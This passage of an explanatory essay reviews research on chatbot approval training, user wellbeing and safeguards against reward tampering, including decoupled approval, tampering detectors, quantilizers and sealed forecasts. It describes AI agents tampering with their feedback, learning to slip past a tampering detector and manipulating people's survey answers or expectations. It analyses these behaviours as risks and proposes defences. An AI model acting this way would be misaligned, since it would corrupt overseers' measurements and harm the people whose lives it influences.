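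*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomized trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether they talked about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

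None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. So an engaging voice did not detectably make people more dependent within a month, though it might be expected to. The trial compared ways of using a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without one. It also didn't compare a chatbot trained heavily on approval with one that wasn't.

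### AI companions

Some people feel better after talking to an AI, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports several studies of apps that offer an artificial friend or partner. In one, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than other activities such as watching YouTube videos. In another, which lasted a week, people felt less lonely after each use but underestimated how much the companion helped.

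Relief like this has some value on most theories of wellbeing, and a hedonist would count it in full. But a person can feel less lonely after every conversation and still grow lonelier over a year if the conversations replace time with friends. Researchers led by Aalto University studied AI companions over two years and concluded that the companions can comfort people in the short term while drawing them away from human relationships, according to *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, an article from the Finnish research institute HIIT.

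*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the largest detailed survey of companion users, found a similar division. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and analyzed 4,664 chat sessions from 237 of them. Only 12% said companionship was their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

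People who used the chatbot more intensively reported higher wellbeing. But at any level of use, those who mainly wanted companionship reported lower wellbeing, and the gap was wider among heavy users and among people who told the chatbot more about themselves. People with fewer close friends and relatives had lower wellbeing and were more likely to use the chatbot for companionship, but there was no sign that it made up for the missing relationships.

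The study later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, and Stanford HAI reported it in *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). The headline goes further than the data. Zhang and colleagues questioned people once and didn't assign anyone to use a companion, so their results can't show which came first. Relying on a chatbot might make people lonelier, but unhappy people might also be more likely to look for a companion. The positive result for heavy use has the same weakness. It also disappeared when the researchers used chat histories to identify companionship, though that analysis covered far fewer people.

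Effects may also depend on how people see the chatbot. According to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who wanted more social connection were more likely to think of their chatbot as human, and those who did reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. This link is also only a correlation, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to see a chatbot as human.

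### The experiment nobody has run

To find out whether training on approval harms people's wellbeing, researchers would need to train an AI on approval, assign real people to use it, and see how they were doing months later. Each of the main studies leaves out at least one of these steps.

| Study | Trained an AI on approval | Real users | Random assignment | Later wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
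| Williams and colleagues | Yes | No | Not applicable | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Luettgau and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | After 2–3 weeks |
| Fang and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Loneliness, over 4 weeks |
| Sharma and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Measured once |

The trials are good reason not to treat approval as a measure of benefit. People preferred the chatbot that made them less willing to apologize, and most followed personal advice that left them no better off than a chat about hobbies. But neither of the trials that followed people for weeks found a lasting fall in wellbeing, so the evidence doesn't show that approval-trained chatbots are making the average user less happy.

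An average could also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a chatbot lowers life satisfaction by 2 points for the most vulnerable 2% of its users and has no effect on the rest. The average falls by only 0.04 points, which a trial with 2,302 people could not detect. The trial would include about 46 of the vulnerable users, but the researchers wouldn't know which ones. Luettgau and colleagues looked for individual harm and found that about 6% to 8% of people got noticeably more depressed or anxious, whichever conversation they had. This result is reassuring about one filtered conversation, but much less so about a chatbot that has learned over many rounds of training which users it can exploit.

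It is also unclear whether life satisfaction would be easier or harder to game than approval. One flattering reply can earn a thumbs-up but would probably barely change how someone rates their whole life. Life satisfaction is also harder to train on because changes in it take time to appear. Anderson and colleagues, who want developers to offer a chatbot optimized for long-term wellbeing, point out that the benefits people care about arrive late and are hard to observe at scale, so developers train on quicker signals. An AI might still shift people's answers over a year of conversations, but no experiment has lasted long enough to test whether it would do so by improving their lives or by changing their expectations.

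## Can wellbeing guide an AI without the measure being corrupted?

Nobody has shown that a measure of wellbeing would stay accurate when a chatbot is trained on it, but developers have to train chatbots on something. In the strongest current proposal, presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2026, Anderson and colleagues argued that every chatbot provider should offer at least one mode trained and tested for users' long-term wellbeing. The mode would be widely available but opt-in.

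### Training on how things turn out

Users of this mode would choose a role for the chatbot. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks a problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. The chatbot would briefly give its reasons when it disagreed, and users could always overrule it.

The developer would reward the chatbot for what happens after the conversation, such as less regret or more progress toward the user's goals. Anderson and colleagues imagine someone who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be true. But after weeks of such answers, the user may have put off looking honestly at the situation, and rating any single reply would not reveal that.

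To learn how things turned out, the developer would send follow-up questions days or weeks later to users who had agreed to answer them. It would use the answers to test the chatbot first, and to train it only once researchers had validated them. Follow-ups are slow and scarce, so the paper describes three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's point of view.
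2. Train a second model to predict from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out, and use its predictions as part of the reward.
3. Compare whole conversations and prefer those that led to less regret.

Only the last of these rewards reported outcomes directly. The others introduce new stand-ins, so a chatbot might learn to bring up other people's viewpoints in every reply, whether or not that helps. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the easily measured features still need checking against outcomes, and that intermediate predictions can't fix a badly chosen target.

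They also answer four objections. People who think ordinary preference training is the best default could keep it, since the new mode is optional. Follow-ups may be noisy and intrusive, but developers already train on engagement, which also affects people's lives and nobody audits. Users who fear paternalism could choose the role and override the advice, although labels and default settings might still steer them. Redesigning the app instead of changing the training would leave the two working against each other.

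These replies are reasonable, but they don't address a chatbot that influences the follow-up answers. The paper says that training should set explicit limits on manipulation, but it doesn't explain how a developer would recognize manipulation in an answer that arrives three weeks later.

### What a delay prevents

Measuring wellbeing after a delay helps against manipulation that wears off or that people discover. A chatbot that had learned to confirm nonexistent bookings would score badly once its users got to the airport. Flattery would score lower if it led people into quarrels they regretted within the month.

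Measuring wellbeing after a delay gives little protection when the AI's influence lasts longer than the delay. An AI could reply to Rosa, the tenant with the damp flat, in two ways. One reply helps her apply for a repair grant, which means forms, phone calls and an argument with her landlord, but gets her a dry flat after six months. The other persuades her that damp is normal in old buildings. Three weeks later she is tired and annoyed after the first reply and content after the second, so the follow-up rewards the wrong one. Asking her after a year would work better, but only if she had heard of the grant by then, because otherwise she wouldn't know what she had missed.

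A chatbot could also improve its record on "progress toward goals" by talking people into easier goals. If people who felt let down ignored the follow-up messages, most of the answers would come from satisfied users.

The longer horizon also creates an incentive to manipulate people slowly. A chatbot rewarded for Rosa's satisfaction next year could increase its reward by lowering her expectations over the year, which wouldn't help a chatbot rewarded only for its next thumbs-up. For today's chatbots the tradeoff is probably worthwhile, because flattery is a known problem and year-long manipulation is so far hypothetical. The tradeoff is worse for the AI in the opening case, which would run public services for years and could influence people in many ways besides conversation.

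### Judging actions the AI did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) start from a similar worry in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, that a personal assistant trained on its user's satisfaction might make the user easier to satisfy. They tested a remedy in a simulated room where an AI collects apples for points. The room also has two blocks, and the distance between them stores the feedback the AI learns from, so the AI can change its recorded score by pushing a block.

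An AI trained in the standard way tampered with the blocks in 78% of its attempts and earned an average of 1.0 real points. Another AI learned from the true score, so it gained nothing from moving the blocks. It earned an average of 14.8 real points, though it still disturbed the blocks in 6% of its attempts.

The researchers replaced the points with a judge's approval of each action, which already accounted for its long-term consequences. The AI then only had to choose the action with the highest expected approval, so it had no reason to set up later chances to tamper. This reduced tampering to 18% with one learning method and 26% with another.

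They then decoupled the feedback from the action by having the AI pick two actions independently at each step, perform one and ask the judge about the other. Tampering fell to 6% with the first method and 12% with the second. The first method earned 13.7 real points, close to the total for the AI that learned from the true score.

An example shows why decoupling helps. Suppose people speaking freely would rate home repairs 6 and threats 1, but threats frighten them into adding 8 points to every rating.

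| Policy in force | Rating of repairs | Rating of threats |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 6 | 1 |
| Threats | 14 | 9 |

An AI that collects ratings of each policy only while it is in force compares a 6 for repairs with a 9 for threats, and chooses threats. A decoupled AI also collects ratings of the policy that isn't in force. If each policy is in force half the time, repairs average 10 and threats average 5, so the AI chooses repairs. The fear raises both ratings equally, so it gives threats no advantage.

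Uesato and colleagues' proof assumes this equal effect, which they think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. A gratitude campaign might mainly increase support for gratitude campaigns. If people would honestly rate it 3 but rate it 11 while it was running, its average would be 7, higher than the 6 for repairs.

The method also needs judges who can foresee the consequences of a policy. In the experiment, the judge was a neural network trained on the true score, but no such network exists for national policy. Citizens would have to judge a description of each policy, and an AI might learn to propose the policies whose descriptions sounded best.

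### Keeping the measurement out of reach

A government could also keep the AI away from the survey. Frey and Stutzer (2011), in *The Use of Happiness Research for Public Policy*, suggest that citizens might set up an institution to collect wellbeing data, as independent of the government as many central banks. The institution could discourage strategic answers by using in-depth interviews and keeping its surveys separate from particular policy decisions. Frey and Stutzer note that nobody has tested how well such rules would work.

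An independent office could protect the stored answers and the published average at fairly low cost, since countries already pay for statistics offices. But the AI could still influence Rosa before the interview.

The office could also collect some indicators that the AI never received as reward. An experiment by Uesato and colleagues provides evidence for this idea, although it was testing something else. They trained a tampering detector and tried it on an AI that had learned without it. The detector caught every attempt in which that AI tampered. They then penalized another AI whenever the detector flagged tampering. This AI eventually learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered in 84% of attempts, often without setting off the detector.

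The same detector was therefore reliable for inspecting a system but not when it was part of the reward. Uesato and colleagues suggest using such a detector to decide whether to deploy a system. A government could similarly keep sleep records, hospital visits and long interviews out of the AI's training, and consult them only when deciding whether to continue the programme. But the AI then couldn't learn from some of the best evidence about how people are doing.

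Repeating an audit can undo its benefit. Suppose a corrupt programme has a 10% chance of passing, and the government sends each failed programme back for changes. If it tries 20 corrupt versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). Even though the developers never trained the AI on the audit, they would have selected the programme by its audit result. To prevent this, the auditors would need fresh indicators or a rule that a failed audit ends the programme.

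### Many indicators instead of one

Frey and Gallus recommend tracking wellbeing with many indicators, including national income, unemployment, inflation and the income distribution. They expect that politicians would find many indicators harder to manipulate than one, and that observers could more easily spot a number that doesn't fit. If an AI has a 90% chance of corrupting any one indicator unnoticed, and these chances are independent, it has only about a 35% chance of corrupting ten unnoticed.

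Frey and Gallus concede that governments manipulate the other indicators too. In the 1980s, for example, the British government tied the headline unemployment rate to the number of people claiming benefits, so each restriction on benefits reduced official unemployment. Frey and Stutzer quote an economist's finding that all but one of the many changes to the count lowered it.

Someone must decide how much each indicator counts in a combined index, and Frey and Stutzer point out that these weights leave plenty of room for manipulation. Keeping the indicators separate avoids the weights, but it leaves the AI with no single score to maximize and the government to decide how to trade one indicator against another, which may be an advantage when an AI has this much influence.

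### Correcting the answers

Calibration questions, in which people rate the lives of fictional characters, could show whether Rosa is using the scale differently. If a campaign has taught her that an ordinary life is an 8, she should also rate a fictional tenant in a damp flat higher than before. Benjamin and colleagues describe a study of Gallup data in which women initially appeared more satisfied than men. But women had also rated fictional people higher, and after a correction for this difference, they came out less satisfied than men.

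A question about a grey circle would not detect a campaign like this, because the campaign changes only how people rate lives. Rosa's rating of the fictional tenant would reveal it, but that rating would also rise if she had sincerely lowered her standards. Correcting for her rating would then remove a change that is a real gain under some theories of wellbeing.

An AI scored on corrected answers could also raise its score by manipulating the correction. Suppose people rate their own lives 6 and a fictional life 5, and the corrected score is the difference, 1. If the AI persuades them that the fictional life is miserable and they lower its rating to 3, the corrected score rises to 3 although nobody is better off. The statistics office could prevent some of this by keeping the fictional lives secret and changing them often.

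Benjamin and colleagues also want to replace the single question with an index that covers everything people care about. Respondents would rate many aspects of their lives and then make choices between imaginary lives that differ in those aspects. Their choices would show how much each aspect matters to them:

change in index = sum over aspects of (weight × change in that aspect)

An earlier study by three of the same economists tried this with 136 aspects and a convenience sample of Americans. Participants' choices gave the most weight to the overall wellbeing of themselves and their family among the personal aspects, and to freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power among the policy aspects.

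A list of 136 aspects takes a lot of survey time, and it can leave something out or count the same thing twice under two names. More seriously, the formula is accurate only for small changes. Suppose Rosa spends ten hours a week with friends and would give up one of them for £20. With fixed weights, the index would rise if she gave up all ten for £210, although she probably values her last remaining hour far more than the first one she gave up. If the government kept measuring the weights as her life changed, the AI would have a reason to change what Rosa wanted, since it could score more by making her care most about whatever was cheapest to provide.

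### Choosing a good option instead of the best

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting how hard an AI optimizes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her idea, warns that an AI told only to make money on the stock market would have no reason to avoid causing a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, ranks a range of ordinary actions by score and picks at random from the top share, *q*.

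Suppose officials have proposed 1,000 policies. One of them, threatening people who report low satisfaction, has the highest score but a true effect on wellbeing of −100. The other 999 follow the earlier bell-curve model, in which half of the variation in scores is error.

| The AI picks from | Chance of threats | Average wellbeing of the other policies picked | Overall expected wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
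| All 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Top 200 | 0.5% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Top 100 | 1% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Top 10 | 10% | 1.9 | −8.3 |
| Top 1 | 100% | none picked | −100 |

Picking from the top 200 works best here because it makes the disaster unlikely, though the AI gives up some of the gain from the very best policies. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains that a quantilizer never chooses an action more than 1/*q* times as often as the original range would. So if choosing at random causes an average of *k* points of hidden harm, a quantilizer causes at most *k* ÷ *q* points on average. In the table *k* is 0.1, so picking from the top 10% causes at most 1 point of hidden harm on average.

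The rule works only if the score never underestimates a policy by more than a fixed amount. Carey proves that if the error has no limit in either direction, only an AI that imitates the original range has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with flawed scores. In all three, they achieved better true results than AIs that maximized the score. But a quantilizer clearly beat imitation of human players in only one game, in which a simulated robot hopped forward. In the other two, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though the theoretical guarantee applied in one of them, a pinball game. Carey's systems only approximated true quantilizers, and according to a comment published in Forethought's newsletter, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

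Small risks also add up. An AI that picked from the top 200 every month for ten years would have about a 45% chance of choosing threats at least once. A quantilizer is also only as safe as the proposals it starts with. If officials like those in Jiangsu submitted 200 of the 1,000 proposals, all of them schemes to coach residents, and these outscored every honest policy, the top 200 would contain no honest policies. A government that used a quantilizer would also have to give up on reaching an average of 8, because ordinary policies rarely raise life satisfaction by two points.

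### Treating reports as evidence

The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues have proposed that an AI should be uncertain about its objective. It would try to do what people really want and treat their reports only as evidence of that. According to Uesato and colleagues, this uncertainty encourages the AI to keep its sources of feedback reliable.

Suppose the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that a housing programme has made Rosa better off. If it has, there is an 80% chance she will answer 8, and if it hasn't, a 20% chance. When she answers 8, the AI should raise its estimate to 80%. But if the AI has frightened her with threats, she will probably answer 8 whether or not the programme helped, so the threats would only destroy information the AI needs, and its estimate would stay at 50%.

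This is an attractive answer to lying, threats and altered records, because it removes the reason for them. It works less well when people sincerely change their minds, because the AI may still choose persuasion if it costs much less than repairs. Suppose the AI gives a 1% chance to the theory that lowering a tenant's standards, as with Rosa, really improves the tenant's life by 3 points, and it can persuade 1,000 tenants for the price of repairing Rosa's flat. The expected gain from persuasion is 30 points (1% × 3 × 1,000), against 3 for the repair. If the AI also sees a 2% chance that persuasion makes each tenant 3 points worse off, persuasion has a net expected loss of 30 points, so the choice depends on small probabilities that nobody knows how to set.

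Getting an AI to estimate its own uncertainty accurately is hard, even when the right probabilities are less debatable. Uesato and colleagues call this a key difficulty for neural networks, and say decoupled approval has the advantage of not requiring such estimates.

### Should anyone maximize wellbeing?

Frey and Stutzer want to use happiness research to inform democratic choices, not to maximize a happiness index. Voters would learn which laws and institutions are associated with more satisfying lives, and parties and citizens would debate the findings as they do other evidence.

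Besides the risk of manipulation, Frey and Stutzer think that maximizing happiness leaves important questions unanswered. If two people suffered the same injury in a car crash, a court that compensated them for lost happiness would pay less to the one who adapted faster, and every victim would have a reason to claim to be adapting slowly. Frey and Stutzer think people should agree on a rule in advance, when nobody knows who will be hurt or how well they will adapt.

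Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, adds that people value having a say, apart from the outcome. In one experiment, a researcher randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose development projects either through representatives or by direct vote. The two methods produced similar projects, but villagers who voted were much more satisfied with the choice. An AI that picked the same projects by itself might therefore lose part of the benefit.

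Stutzer is replying to the economists Frijters, Clark, Krekel and Layard, who want wellbeing to be the goal of government. To judge a new regulation, they would "simply add up its effects on happiness". Supporters of a wellbeing goal can fairly reply that most of Frey and Stutzer's examples of manipulation concern GDP, public debt and unemployment. If governments manipulate those figures too, refusing to target wellbeing won't end the manipulation, and may only mean that governments compete over numbers that matter less to people.

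Burger and colleagues, who want life satisfaction as a headline indicator, add that the alternative measures aren't neutral. They cite a comparison of six measures of progress, in which the measures created by governments and other powerful institutions tended to rank countries much as GDP does. A government that avoids a happiness target may therefore end up pursuing economic growth by default.

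This is a strong argument against replacing wellbeing with another target, but it doesn't address Frey and Stutzer's broader objection to tying decisions mechanically to any indicator. Burger and colleagues don't propose doing that. The two sides disagree about how prominent measured wellbeing should be in politics, but neither position supports making it an AI's sole reward.

An AI could still help a democracy by forecasting how each policy would affect wellbeing and leaving the choice to people. Its developers would reward accurate forecasts instead of high wellbeing scores. But the AI might influence people to make its forecasts come true. Uesato and colleagues mention a solution by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke, in which developers never train an AI on an answer that a person has seen. For example, an office could seal a random 50 of every 1,000 forecasts and reward the AI only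 for those. Since nobody reads the sealed forecasts until the results are in, they can't affect what happens.

This also has drawbacks. Democratic decisions are slow, and children and future generations can't vote. If the AI had other ways to influence the country, sealing its forecasts wouldn't stop it from using them. But an AI that can only make forecasts has far fewer ways to corrupt a report than one that runs housing, health and public information.

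Each safeguard protects different links in the chain from Rosa's circumstances to the published average.

| Safeguard | Links it helps protect | What the AI could still exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed follow-ups | Judgement and answer, against short-lived influence | Lasting changes in people's standards |
| Decoupled approval | Judgement and answer, if influence affects all ratings equally | Campaigns that win approval for themselves |
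| Independent statistics office | Record and published average | Anything that affects people before the interview |
| Indicators held back from training | All, by exposing mismatches | Repeated audits until a corrupt programme passes |
| Many indicators | Answer, record and published average | One action that moves every indicator |
| Calibration questions | Answer | People's ratings of the fictional lives |
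| Preference-weighted index | Circumstances and experience that one question would miss | Large changes that make the weights wrong, or changes in what people want |
| Quantilizer | All, by making extreme choices rare | Corrupt schemes among the ordinary proposals |
| Uncertainty about the objective | Answer, record and published average | Cheap persuasion that might count as a benefit |
| Forecasts for human decisions | All, by removing the reward for a higher score | Any other influence it has over the results |
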